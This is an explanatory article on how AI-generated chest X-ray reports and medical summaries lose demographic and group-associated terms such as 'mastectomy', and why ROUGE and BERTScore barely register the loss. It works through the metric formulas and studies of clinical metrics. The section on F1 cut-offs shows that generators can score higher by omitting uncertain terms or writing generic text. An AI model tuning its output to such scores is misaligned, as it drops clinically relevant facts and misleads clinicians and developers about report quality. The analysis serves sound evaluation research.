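# How generated medical reports lose demographic terms, and why ROUGE and BERTScore miss it

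## What it means for a medical report to erase a demographic term

Radiology report generation uses AI to write the text that a radiologist would otherwise write about a medical image. Similar systems summarise patients' care records and published research. Developers usually judge such a system by comparing its output with what a human expert wrote about the same material. They rely on automatic scores because nobody can check thousands of reports by hand. Two common scores are ROUGE, which matches words, and BERTScore, which matches numerical representations of words. Generated text can score well on both and still lack words that bear on a patient's sex, age or other group. The systematic loss of such words, or of their link to a group, is called semantic erasure.

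Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say*, trained a model to write chest X-ray reports and compared its output with radiologists' reports on a sample of 2,000 X-rays. At its two most predictable settings, the model reached a BERTScore of 0.78, the highest of any setting they tried. Taken together, the reports generated at those settings used only 22 to 38 different words. The radiologists had used "mastectomy", the surgical removal of a breast, mainly for women, but that link was gone in the generated reports. The model probably never produced the word, since it used so few words and most of them described normal findings. This is an inference, because Parikh and colleagues report the lost link but not a count of mentions.

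### From image to report

A chest X-ray report generator takes one or more images and often some text, such as the indication (the reason for the examination). It writes the findings section of a report and sometimes an impression, the radiologist's short conclusion. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine such models. They gave each model an examination's images, indication, and notes on technique and comparison scans, and had it generate the findings.

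The model builds this text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text. A common word is often a single token, while a rarer word such as "mastectomy" may take several. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a decoding rule uses those probabilities to choose one. When people count words in finished reports, they use "token" to mean each occurrence of a word, so "no effusion, no pneumothorax" has four tokens but only three different words.

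The reference report is the human-written text against which a generated report is compared. For the mastectomy case, the references came from *ReXGradient-160K* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 160,000 chest X-ray studies of 109,487 patients at 79 American medical sites. Radiologists wrote those reports while caring for patients, and another radiologist could have described the same image quite differently without being wrong. One might list the clear lungs and the absent effusion, while another might write only "No acute cardiothoracic abnormality." Jeong and colleagues used a language model to rewrite references in twelve such ways (more or less detail, other synonyms, normal findings listed or left out) and asked 13 radiologists to check the results. The rewritten report kept the clinical interpretation of the original in 98.8% of 480 pairs. So a word that appears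 in the reference but not in the generated report may be a loss, but its absence alone doesn't establish that.

### Three kinds of wording that can go missing

An explicit demographic term, such as "woman" or "older adult", names a group. Chest X-ray findings may contain few of these terms. In an illustrative report from *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the indication describes the patient as a woman, but the radiologist's conclusions don't mention her sex. Such terms matter much more in summaries of medical research, because a result may hold only for the people in the study. For example, a drug that is safe for adults may harm children, as *LLMs Do Not See Age* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2025) points out. That paper supplies the main evidence on explicit terms, but it covers only age, and only in summaries of published studies rather than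 patients' own records.

"Mastectomy" is a group-associated term, a clinical word that writers use more often for one group than for another. The association is statistical, since men have mastectomies too. Similarly, "AICD", an implanted defibrillator, appeared more often in the radiologists' reports about men, although the term doesn't refer to men. The chest X-ray evidence concerns group-associated terms for sex only, with patients classified as female or male.

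A third kind of wording describes how serious a patient's needs are and has no visible connection with any group. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, found that one model more often gave a man a "complex medical history" where a woman with identical notes had just a "medical history". A list of demographic terms would not include "complex", so its absence shows up only when someone compares the summaries for the two sexes. The texts were care records of older people in London. Rickman excluded any that referred to a mastectomy, because changing the patient's sex would not have left a comparable case, so the results have no bearing on the word in the X-ray example. The evidence on the three kinds of wording overlaps very little because the texts and groups differ. A finding about age terms in research summaries can't be applied to breast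 surgery in X-ray reports without further argument.

### A definition with six components

Showing that a missing word wrongs somebody takes more than counting the omission. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) sets out what else is needed. It defines erasure as the de-emphasis of a target in an object of analysis that should reflect some base knowledge. One recognises erasure by comparing the object with an alternative that does less to reproduce a set of background conditions. Liu, Goel and colleagues based this definition on earlier writing about erasure, in natural language processing (NLP) and in fields such as sociology and law, and on discussions of example outputs from language systems. When they applied it to nine NLP papers, they found that the papers often left parts of the reasoning implicit.

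In the original example, a system summarises a news article about a police shooting with the words "He then died in an officer-involved shooting." The target is the role of the police, the object of analysis is the summary, and the base knowledge is the article, which makes clear who fired. A better alternative would be "police officers shot and killed him". The de-emphasis lies in the summary's phrasing, which hides who shot him. The background conditions are the news media's record of playing down police violence, which a summary ought not to continue.

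In the mastectomy example, the target of the erasure is best understood as a fact about certain patients, that a surgeon has removed a breast, and through that fact, a part of women's medical history. Naming "women" as the target would claim more than the loss of a single word can support.

Erasure in medical reports has to be analyzed across the whole set of generated reports. Liu and colleagues observe that researchers mostly identify erasure from patterns across many outputs, and they encourage people to look for cases that a single output could establish. A single medical report can't establish erasure here, because a radiologist in a hurry might also leave out an old operation. One report without the term is weak evidence compared with two thousand in which the term is no longer associated with women.

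The base knowledge is the X-ray and any text the generator receives. A mastectomy often leaves a visible sign on the X-ray. Radiopaedia's *Absent breast shadow*, an entry in an online collection of radiology cases, gives the missing outline of a breast as the sign of a mastectomy and calls it a classic examination case.

Another entry, Radiopaedia's *Mastectomy and axillary node clearance*, gives a fuller report. It begins "Absent left breast outline in keeping with a mastectomy" and attributes the darker look of that side of the chest to the operation. Mentioning the mastectomy is clinically useful because the lung looks unusually dark when there is less tissue in the way of the X-ray beam, and a reader who does not know about the surgery may look for the cause in the lung.

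The de-emphasis is mostly removal. Liu and colleagues also list other mechanisms, such as generic descriptions, incorrect additions and emphasis on something else. A stock report of normal findings combines several of these by omitting the operation and describing clear lungs instead.

The background conditions are the weak point, because Parikh and colleagues discuss demographic fairness in general terms and do not tie the loss of "mastectomy" to any particular history. Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, cite relevant findings that men receive treatment more often than women with equally severe symptoms for coronary artery disease, irritable bowel syndrome and neck pain, and that women have higher excess mortality after heart attacks even after adjustment for treatment. These findings concern care, so applying them to X-ray reports requires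 arguing that medicine has paid too little attention to women's conditions and that reports omitting those conditions continue the neglect. That argument is reasonable, but no one has measured whether omitting "mastectomy" has this effect. The severity wording in care records is easier to tie to a history. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes a long-criticised habit of recasting women's physical complaints as emotional ones, and a summary that softens a woman's diagnoses comes close to repeating that habit.

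Liu and colleagues count an omission as erasure only if it reproduces a harmful pattern, and in one example they decline to find erasure for lack of such a pattern. A news article described thieves who posed as police officers in Edinburgh and robbed tourists. It identified victims as Chilean and Chinese and the suspects as southern European. An automatic summary left out every nationality. This was de-emphasis, because the summary lacked information that was in the source. But they could not identify a harmful pattern that the omission would reproduce, and without one they could not even be sure that a summary with the nationalities would be better. By that standard, a count of missing words establishes only de-emphasis. As a term for what auditors measure in medical text, "semantic erasure" therefore means only the systematic loss of demographic terms, or of their link to a group, relative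 to the references. It leaves open whether the loss is a harm in the fuller sense.

### Omissions that are not erasure

A patient may have had a breast reconstruction that leaves both outlines looking ordinary on the X-ray. The radiologist knows about the mastectomy from the patient's notes and includes it in the report. The generator receives only the image, so the mastectomy was never part of the base knowledge. The generator would be guessing if it wrote "mastectomy", so it is correct to leave the word out.

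Such situations are common because radiologists know a great deal that the image does not show. Nguyen and colleagues list earlier scans, past treatment and conversations with other doctors among the things that shape a report. By their keyword count, 52.6% of the training reports in MIMIC-CXR, a widely used chest X-ray collection, refer to earlier studies, and 1.2% to earlier procedures. Ultrasound reports have a further problem because the archive keeps only a few still frames of a moving examination. In *Beyond Report Imitation* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues showed a radiologist the archived frames next to individual statements from the original reports. The radiologist marked 25.2% of the checkable statements as unsupported by the frames, though they may well have been true of the full examination. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025)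 documents that models that learn to imitate unsupported statements produce phrases such as "unchanged" for patients who have no earlier scan.

As a working rule, a model is at fault for omitting a fact only if that fact appears in the image or the input text. This has to be checked fact by fact. Nguyen and colleagues cleaned their reference reports by category, and treated past procedures as impossible to infer from an image. That is sensible for most procedures, but a mastectomy is often visible, and such a rule would delete the word from the references. An audit against the cleaned references would then not detect that a generated report had omitted it.

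Radiologists also decide what to mention based on its relevance to the question they were asked. Among reports without a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), Nguyen and colleagues found that radiologists explicitly ruled the condition out in 42.7% of cases if the indication had raised it and in 9.1% if it had not. Similarly, a report may omit an old operation because it is irrelevant to the question. Such choices should even out over a large sample, unless the generator consistently favors mentioning or omitting something for one group.

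One complication is that, for Liu and colleagues, what counts as base knowledge depends on what people expect from a system. Their example is a question-answering system trained only on English text, whose users reasonably expect it to know about the rest of the world. A hospital could likewise hold that a report should reflect the patient's history, and that developers cause the omission by giving the generator only an image. On that view, when a fact is missing from the input, the fault lies with the people who designed the system rather than with the model.

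### Removing gendered words on purpose

Some researchers have deliberately removed gendered words from clinical text because a classifier that predicts a diagnosis from a doctor's notes can also detect the patient's sex and rely on it when it should not. Minot and colleagues ranked the words in intensive-care notes by how much each contributed to the difference between notes on women and notes on men, then deleted them starting from the top. Deleting the first 268 words, which accounted for 10% of the difference, cut a classifier's ability to tell the patient's sex from above 0.9 to about 0.2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By contrast, for six of ten medical conditions, classifier performance did not fall noticeably until they had deleted words accounting for roughly 80% of the difference.

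They also tried the simpler method of deleting 20 obvious words, such as pronouns, from a smaller set of notes. The sex classifier performed at chance after brief training, but after longer training it reached 0.88, compared with 0.94 when the words were left in. Explicit terms are therefore only part of what marks a text as being about a woman or a man, and anyone who wants to hide sex from a classifier also has to remove group-associated terms such as "hysterectomy", which ranked high on the list for deletion.

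Erasing demographic terms from a classifier's input can be sound, because the output is a label and no clinician reads the trimmed text. The original note stays in the record, and the researchers can measure how much the deletion reduces the classifier's performance. The reduction is not always small. Urinary tract infection is far more common among the women in these data, and its classifier lost all its predictive power under heavy trimming, although it had been weak from the start.

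*Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) describes radiology reports as communication between clinicians, legal records and a reference for later examinations. All of these uses depend on the text itself. If a summary omits "hysterectomy", a surgeon cannot tell from it that the original notes recorded the removal of the patient's uterus. Even when editing reports for privacy, *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation* (2025) keeps some demographic terms. It instructs a language model to remove names, dates and institutions, but adds, "Retain sex and age information if present."

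The best argument for removing demographic terms from a record is that human readers have biases too. If care managers give less care to women than to men with the same needs, a summary that conceals sex might lead to fairer decisions. That could be worth testing for a particular decision, using a blinded copy that staff make from the complete record and discard afterwards. The argument does not justify a generator that drops the terms from the record itself, because the next reader may need them to choose a dose or make a diagnosis.

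## How ROUGE and BERTScore are computed, and what one missing word costs

ROUGE and BERTScore compare the generated report with the reference report, without using the X-ray or any information about the patient. Their formulas are short enough that we can work out by hand how much a missing "mastectomy" lowers each score.

### ROUGE

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 to evaluate automatic summaries. It is a family of scores, and the simplest, ROUGE-1, compares single words and ignores their order. Call the reference $x$ and the generated text $y$, write $|x|$ and $|y|$ for their lengths in tokens, and let $m$ be the number of matching words. Repeats count, but only as often as both texts contain them: if the reference has "no" twice and the generated text has it three times, that makes two matches. Precision $P$ is the share of the generated text that matches, and recall $R$ is the share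 of the reference that matches. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two:

$$P=\frac{m}{|y|},\qquad R=\frac{m}{|x|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2m}{|x|+|y|}$$

The R in ROUGE stands for "recall-oriented", and Lin's ROUGE-1 was a recall score. Recent medical work also reports F1. For example, *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) used it to grade language models' corrections of errors in clinical notes.

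ROUGE-L takes order into account. It replaces $m$ with $\ell$, the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

$$P_L=\frac{\ell}{|y|},\qquad R_L=\frac{\ell}{|x|},\qquad F_L=\frac{2\ell}{|x|+|y|}$$

"No effusion or pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax or effusion" mean the same thing. If a radiologist writes the first and the model writes the second, ROUGE-1 is a perfect 1, but ROUGE-L is only 0.5 because at most two of the four words (such as "no" and "or") appear in the same order in both.

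Both versions give credit only for identical words. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with the reference "people like foreign cars". "Consumers prefer imported cars" is a good paraphrase but shares only one word with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.25. "People like visiting places abroad" means something else but shares two words and gets 0.44. The paper makes this point about two older translation metrics, and ROUGE-1 also scores the wrong sentence higher.

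### BERTScore

BERTScore addresses this problem by matching representations rather than words. A language model such as BERT turns each token in a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors are contextual, meaning they depend on the surrounding words, so "left" has one vector in "left lung" and another in "the patient left". BERTScore compares two tokens by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and decreases as the angle between them grows.

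Each token in one text is then paired with its most similar token in the other. The matching is greedy: several tokens may pair with the same partner, and nothing forces the pairs to make sense as a whole. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the formulas are

$$R_{\mathrm{BERT}}=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{x_i\in x}\max_{y_j\in y}\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j,\qquad P_{\mathrm{BERT}}=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{y_j\in y}\max_{x_i\in x}\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j$$

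$$F_{\mathrm{BERT}}=\frac{2\,P_{\mathrm{BERT}}\,R_{\mathrm{BERT}}}{P_{\mathrm{BERT}}+R_{\mathrm{BERT}}}$$

Recall goes through the reference token by token and averages the best similarities. Precision does the same for the generated text.

There are two optional extras. One is a weight for rarity, called inverse document frequency or idf. If $M_w$ of the $M$ reference texts contain the token $w$, its weight is

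$$\mathrm{idf}(w)=-\log\frac{M_w}{M}$$

and recall becomes a weighted average:

$$R_{\mathrm{BERT}}=\frac{\sum_{x_i\in x}\mathrm{idf}(x_i)\,\max_{y_j\in y}\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j}{\sum_{x_i\in x}\mathrm{idf}(x_i)}$$

Words that occur in fewer references have larger weights, and a word that occurs in every reference has a weight of zero, apart from a small smoothing term.

The other extra is baseline rescaling. Even unrelated sentences tend to have fairly high cosine similarities, so raw scores crowd into a narrow band near the top of the scale. Zhang and colleagues paired up random sentences, a million pairs for each language and model, and took the average score $b$ as a baseline. The rescaled recall is

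$$\hat R_{\mathrm{BERT}}=\frac{R_{\mathrm{BERT}}-b}{1-b}$$

and precision and F1 work the same way. One English-to-German translation system went from 0.867 to 0.656 under this procedure without any change in its output. Rescaling makes scores easier to read but does not change which of two systems ranks higher.

BERTScore also depends on the model that supplies the vectors. For English, Zhang and colleagues recommend RoBERTa, a large general-purpose model. Ahmed and colleagues used a different one, and Parikh and colleagues used CheXbert, which is specialised in chest X-ray reports. Scores computed with different models are therefore not comparable.

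In its original tests, on the output of 363 translation and captioning systems, BERTScore agreed with human raters better than earlier metrics did. But those raters judged overall quality, and a metric can track that well even if its score barely changes when a single word does.

### The price of "mastectomy"

Suppose a reference report has 50 tokens and the generated report is identical except that it omits "mastectomy". All 49 generated tokens match, so ROUGE-1 precision is 1. Recall is 49/50, or 0.98, and F1 is 98/99, or about 0.990. The ROUGE-L scores are the same because the remaining tokens are still in order.

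For BERTScore, assume that "mastectomy" is a single token and that its best match among the remaining words has a cosine similarity of 0.6, a value chosen for illustration. The other 49 reference tokens match their identical counterparts with a similarity of 1. Recall is then (49 + 0.6)/50 = 0.992, precision is 1, and F1 is about 0.996. BERTScore therefore drops less than half as much as ROUGE-1.

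This calculation ignores changes in the other embeddings. The embeddings are contextual, so removing "mastectomy" also shifts the vectors of its neighbours, and their matches drop slightly below 1. If the tokenizer splits "mastectomy" into three pieces, each with a best match of 0.6, the reference has 52 tokens and F1 falls to 0.988. Omitting a long, rare word can therefore lower BERTScore slightly more than omitting a short, common one, but only because the tokenizer splits it into more pieces.

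If the same loss occurs in 30 of 2,000 reports and the other 1,970 are unchanged, mean ROUGE-1 falls by 0.0101 × 30/2,000, or about 0.00015, and mean BERTScore falls by about 0.00006. Parikh and colleagues give both scores to two decimals, so rounding would hide a drop of this size. Ahmed and colleagues give four decimals, and even then only the last digit would change, by one or two.

Real generated reports are far from identical to their references. At its two most predictable settings, the model that Parikh and colleagues trained had a ROUGE-1 of 0.34 to 0.35, which means 17 or 18 matching words if both texts have 50 tokens. One more correct word would add about 0.016 to that report's score. Missing that word in 30 of 2,000 reports lowers the average score by 0.00025, which is more than before but still far too little to see.

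### Why the scores barely move

One reason is that every token counts about equally. ROUGE-1 falls by the same 0.010 whether the missing word is "mastectomy" or "the". Since common words make up most of any text, a metric like this mostly measures how well a model reproduces them. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia, 2020) demonstrates this by replacing words in human-written image captions with a placeholder. Replacing every "a" cut ROUGE-L from 47.4 to 34.8 on a 100-point scale, while replacing every "people" cut it only to 47.0. BERTScore without rarity weights is also a plain average over tokens, including punctuation by default.

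BERTScore recognises paraphrases by giving partial credit for related words, but this also creates a further weakness. Words count as related, roughly, if they appear in similar contexts, and opposites often do. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), a study of sentiment in translated text, gives "great" and "terrible" as an example of words whose vectors lie close together for this reason. *FinNuE* (2025) describes the same effect with numbers in financial text, where "4" pairs with "40" at a high similarity because they share a digit. In one example from *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised the score slightly.

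Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore has difficulty with factual errors. In one of their examples, a translation says that people lack knowledge of English where the reference says German. Human raters ranked it 558th out of 560 translations, but it ranked 131st by BERTScore. Explicit demographic terms seem especially prone to this problem because "woman" and "man" fit into nearly all the same sentences. When Caglayan and colleagues changed every "woman" in the captions to "man", BERTScore fell from 0.551 to 0.549. Captions are not medical reports, but the BERTScore formula is the same for both.

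Averaging over reports would also hide the loss, even if the metric handled each report perfectly. If a metric gave a report zero for missing "mastectomy", 30 such reports among 2,000 would lower the mean by at most 0.015. A developer comparing two systems would probably take a difference of that size for an ordinary trade-off between them.

Finally, neither formula takes patient groups into account, so shuffling the patients' sex labels at random would leave every score unchanged. This matters most for the link between a word and a group, rather than the word itself. Suppose a model wrongly writes "mastectomy" in 30 reports. If the rest of the text is the same, ROUGE-1 falls by the same amount whether those patients are women or men, but only the errors in men's reports weaken the word's association with women. Parikh and colleagues also trained versions of their model on data in which 67%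 of the examples came from men, or 67% from women. BERTScore stayed between 0.76 and 0.78 across these versions.

### Would rarity weights or separate scores help?

Two of these causes suggest obvious fixes. Evaluators can turn on idf weights so that words no longer count equally, and they can compute the score separately for women and men, since the formula itself ignores groups.

The idf weight is higher for rarer words. If "mastectomy" occurs in 30 of 2,000 references, its weight is about 4.2 (with natural logarithms). If the other 49 tokens have an average weight of 1, which is the weight of a word that occurs in 37% of the references, BERTScore recall for the report without "mastectomy" is (49 + 4.2 × 0.6)/53.2, or 0.968, and F1 is 0.984. The loss in F1 is four times as large as without the weights. Someone looking at that one report might notice it, but averaged over the whole sample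 it is 0.00024.

Weighting words by rarity also has a drawback, because rarity is a poor guide to clinical importance. A radiologist's misspelling or pet phrase is rare too, and failing to reproduce it would lower a model's score just as much. Zhang and colleagues found that idf weights helped slightly or not at all in translation, but in image captioning they raised the correlation between BERTScore recall and human judgments from 0.888 to 0.917. They suggest that the value of the weights depends on the domain, so a developer would have to test them on radiology reports before relying on them.

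Scoring women and men separately does not reveal the loss on its own either. If the sample contains 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and all 30 missing mentions concern women, the women's mean ROUGE-1 falls by 0.0003 and the men's does not change. The women's mean idf-weighted BERTScore falls by about 0.0005. Both losses still round to zero at two decimals.

A gap between the scores for women and men would be hard to interpret, because it might exist only because one group has longer reports or more abnormal findings. Equal scores can also hide lost terms. A model that drops "mastectomy" for women and "AICD" for men equally often could score the same for both, although each group has lost a term associated with it. Separate scores can reveal that a model writes much worse reports for one group in general, but they can't show whether a particular word is missing. Finding that out requires selecting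 the reports whose references contain the word and checking whether the generated versions do too, which is counting a term rather than measuring overlap.

### Why leaving a word out can raise the score

In the 50-token example, leaving out "mastectomy" lowers the score by only 0.010, because it reduces recall. Replacing it with a wrong word lowers the score by 0.020, because that reduces precision as well. A generator has no access to the reference, so when a term is uncertain, omitting it may score higher than guessing.

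How unsure it has to be follows from a result about F1 in general. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, studied systems that decide which labels apply to an item, such as which subject tags belong on an article. In that setting

$$F_1=\frac{2\,tp}{2\,tp+fp+fn}$$

where $tp$ is the number of correct labels, $fp$ the number of wrong ones and $fn$ the number of missed ones. They proved that a system maximises F1 by including a label only if its probability is at least half of the best F1 it can achieve. The proof assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, so that labels given a probability of 20% turn out to be correct 20% of the time.

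ROUGE-1 has the same form, with words in place of labels, and a few lines of algebra show where the half comes from. Let a draft report have $m$ expected matches, and let $N=|x|+|y|$ be the combined length of the two texts, so that $F_1=2m/N$. Adding a word that has probability $p$ of matching one in the reference changes the expected score to $2(m+p)/(N+1)$. This is an improvement only if

$$\frac{2(m+p)}{N+1}>\frac{2m}{N}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{m}{N}=\frac{F_1}{2}$$

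At a ROUGE-1 of 0.35, the cut-off is therefore about 0.17. Suppose a generator can identify the patient as a woman but has no information about earlier surgery. In the sample above, 30 of 1,000 women have "mastectomy" in their reference, so the best available estimate of the word's probability is 0.03. That is well below the cut-off, so including the word would lower the expected score for a typical report from 0.350 to about 0.347. The same holds for every woman in the sample, so the policy with the highest expected score never mentions mastectomy.

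The relevant probability is the one for the individual patient, given the image. If the model detects that a breast outline is missing and gives "mastectomy" a 60% chance of appearing in the reference, writing the word raises the expected score. F1 therefore penalises rare words only when the model cannot predict them. That can happen even when the sign is plain to see, for at least two reasons. If radiologists mention an old mastectomy in only 15% of the relevant reports, because it seldom bears on the question they were asked, the word stays under the cut-off however well the model interprets the image. Radiologists may also phrase it differently. If there is a 30% chance that the reference mentions the operation, split evenly between "mastectomy", "absent breast shadow" and "postsurgical change", each wording has only a 10% chance.

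The rule applies to ROUGE only approximately. Mean ROUGE averages separate scores for short texts, whereas a fixed cut-off works best when one F1 covers many decisions. *Optimizing F-Measures* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2012) proved that using a fixed cut-off and maximising the expected F-measure directly are equivalent on large test sets, but a 50-word report is not large. The paper's fast method for finding the best set of labels also assumes that the labels are independent of one another, which words in a sentence are not. To mention a mastectomy, a model has to write something like "status post left mastectomy", and the same algebra then requires the average probability of the added words to exceed the cut-off. That may make the mention easier to justify, if the reference is likely to contain "left" anyway, or harder. ROUGE-L also requires the words to be in the right order.

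The result is similar for BERTScore. A wrong word still earns partial credit, but raw precision is already high, so a mediocre match lowers it. At the most predictable setting, Parikh and colleagues report a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.75. If a wrong word's best match is again 0.6 and the two texts are equally long, the cut-off is about 0.23. This figure is rough because it depends on the assumed 0.6, but 3% is far below it.

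This argument describes which reports score best on ROUGE, and doesn't assume that models are trained to maximise it. It affects real systems to the extent that developers use the score to choose which system to keep. Zhang and colleagues recommend BERTScore for one such choice, deciding when to stop training, and point out that developers could also train on it directly.

There is some evidence that generic text gets high ROUGE scores. Caglayan and colleagues searched the training captions of a video dataset for the single sentence that would score best if used for every test video. It was "A man is playing", which got a ROUGE-L of 59.7, compared with 71.5 for the best system at the time. The dataset has up to 41 reference captions per video, which gives a vague sentence many chances to match, so the figure would be lower with the single reference that an X-ray usually has. They also scored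 human captions against other people's captions of the same photographs. The human captions got a ROUGE-L of 46.7, while a captioning model's got 53.0. A likely reason is that people mention details that others leave out, which lowers their scores. Something similar may happen with doctors. Ahmed and colleagues cite the scores of two physicians who corrected clinical notes, for comparison with models. One was better than every model at telling whether a note contained an error, but that physician's corrections had a ROUGE-1 of only 0.39, compared with 0.73 for the other's.

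To remove the incentive, one could compute F1 separately for each word and average the results, so that "mastectomy" counts as much as "lungs", but a report generator tuned to this average might write "mastectomy" for a great many women who never had one. Lipton and colleagues show that under such a score, each label's cut-off is half of the best F1 achievable for that label. For a rare label that the system cannot predict, both are close to zero. When they tried this on biomedical articles with 26,853 possible subject tags, the system with the best average put the tag "Platypus" on more than a third of the articles.

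## Tests of whether the metrics notice clinical errors

The calculations above use an invented 50-word report. Researchers have run similar checks on real reports by inserting a known error into a copy and scoring it against the original. An unaltered copy normally gets a perfect score, so any drop is the penalty for the error. The size of the drop means little on its own, because almost any edit lowers an overlap score. The better tests therefore also score a harmless edit, such as a synonym or the removal of a stock phrase. A useful metric's score should drop much further for the error than for the harmless edit.

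These tests make errors easier to detect than they would be in practice, because everything except the planted error still matches the reference. A real generated report may share only a third of its words with the reference, so ordinary differences in wording could hide the drop in score that an error causes.

### Metrics built for radiology

Most of these tests also cover metrics that compare clinical content rather than wording. Four of them come up repeatedly.

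CheXbert is a classifier that assigns a status, such as present or absent, to each of 14 fixed labels for a chest X-ray report. CheXbert F1 measures how well the statuses for the generated report match those for the reference report. (Parikh and colleagues instead used the model to produce vectors for BERTScore.) CheXbert F1 drops when the generated report omits a finding that has its own label, but it doesn't account for location or severity. One label covers all support devices, so omitting "AICD" doesn't change the score if the report still mentions a feeding tube. No label covers past operations, so omitting "mastectomy" normally doesn't change the score either.

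RadGraph extracts entities (anatomical terms and observations) from a report, along with the relations between them, such as an opacity being located in the left lung. RadGraph F1 measures the overlap between what it extracts from the reference report and from the generated one. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RadSEM* that the score can be no better than the extractor. If the extractor recognises "mastectomy", a generated report that omits the word loses one entity. If the reference has 20 entities and the generated report has only the other 19, F1 over entities is 38/39, or 0.974. This loss of 0.026 is larger than the 0.010 loss in ROUGE-1 in the 50-word example, because F1 over entities doesn't count words like "the".

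RaTEScore also extracts medical entities, but it compares their vectors and gives some types, such as diagnoses, more weight. It can therefore match synonyms and still distinguish "effusion" from "no effusion". It can detect a missing operation if the extractor identifies the operation. The penalty may be small, though, because a related entity still in the report, such as "surgical clips", could receive partial credit in its place.

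GREEN uses a language model to list the discrepancies between two reports, and computes a score from the counts. According to *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), GREEN's error categories come from ReXVal, a dataset in which six radiologists counted errors of six kinds, including omitted findings. GREEN has no fixed vocabulary, so of the four metrics it has the best chance of catching a missing mastectomy. But it will do so only if the language model treats an old operation as a finding and its omission as significant. Radiologists themselves disagree about significant omissions. When Li and colleagues compared the six radiologists' counts of them, the average correlation between two radiologists was only 0.41 to 0.45.

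None of the four metrics compares groups of patients. Like ROUGE and BERTScore, each scores one pair of reports at a time without using the patient's sex, so its average can't show that a loss affected women in particular. An auditor could sort GREEN's written error lists by sex in a separate analysis.

In *A multicenter benchmark and clinically structured metric for coronary CTA report generation*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a metric for reports on CT scans of the heart's arteries. It converts each report into vessels, segments, abnormalities and severities. On 30 cases held back for testing, its scores correlated at 0.97 with radiologists' scores and fell steadily as the researchers removed more of the key clinical information. But it would not register the loss of a word outside those four categories. RadSEM, the metric that Yang and colleagues propose, discards patient history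 before scoring, so it might drop "status post mastectomy" as history but keep "absent left breast outline" as a finding, although both record the same operation.

### Deleting findings

Erasure mostly happens by omission, so the most relevant tests are those that delete text. In *Image-aware Evaluation of Generated Medical Reports*, Dawidowicz, Hirsch and Tal (2024) sampled 440 chest X-ray reports from MIMIC-CXR and edited them by hand. In 238 cases they removed a sentence describing a pathology. In another 119 they removed a sentence that no model could be expected to write from the image, such as a note that the doctor had called the nurse.

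| Average score after removing | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | CheXbert | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an unimportant sentence | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| a pathology sentence | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

ROUGE-L penalised the loss of a diagnosis and the loss of a phone call equally, and BERTScore differed by 0.01 between the two cases. The two clinical metrics did distinguish them, but the sentences deleted to remove diagnoses described pathologies, which those metrics are designed to detect.

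In the same paper, Dawidowicz and colleagues also tested the effect of wording. They assembled a standard normal report from the most common sentences in reports without abnormalities, then compared it with 207 normal reports written by radiologists. The clinical content was the same, yet ROUGE-L averaged 0.33 and BERTScore 0.51. On both metrics, these pairs scored much lower than a report paired with a copy of itself that lacked the diagnosis.

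Dawidowicz and colleagues propose their own metric, VLScore, which places the image and both reports in a shared vector space and measures how close they are. It averaged 0.69 for reports missing a pathology and 0.84 for reports missing an unimportant sentence, the widest gap of any metric they tried. VLScore does not use a list of labels, so it might also respond when a report omits an operation that is visible on the X-ray, but the experiment did not test operations separately.

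Yang and colleagues ran a larger test with 2,448 X-ray, CT and MRI reports from one hospital, translated into English. A language model rewrote each report at five levels of severity. The first changed only the wording. The second changed one abnormal finding to normal, and the third changed two. The fourth made every abnormal finding normal and removed any mention of devices, leaving something close to the generic normal report that a weak generator might produce for every patient. The fifth reversed every statement, so normal findings also became abnormal.

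A sound metric should score each level below the one before. ROUGE-1 ordered neighbouring levels correctly 54.7% of the time, GREEN 55.7% and RaTEScore 70.5%, with ties counted as failures. ROUGE-1 scored the fully reversed report above the all-normal one in 61% of cases, probably because the reversed report brings back words for abnormalities that the reference also contains. RadSEM reached 95.0%, but the test edits reports in the same single-finding units that RadSEM scores, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. GREEN scored the report with one abnormality changed to normal below the merely reworded one in only 54% of cases, so a language model that looks for errors can still miss a single lost finding.

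### Inserting errors

In *CTEST-METRIC*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to insert one, two or multiple errors into reference reports from CT-RATE, a public collection of 50,188 chest CT scans with reports. They then scored the altered reports with eight metrics. They don't say how many reports they altered or how many errors "multiple" stands for.

When reports contained multiple errors, BERTScore F1 fell by about 0.02, the least of the eight metrics, while RadGraph F1 fell by 0.40 and GREEN by 0.61. If these are raw scores, part of the gap comes from scale, because BERTScore has a narrow range and 0.02 is a larger share of it than it appears. Even so, a developer who reads BERTScore to two decimals would mistake a report with multiple errors for a nearly perfect one.

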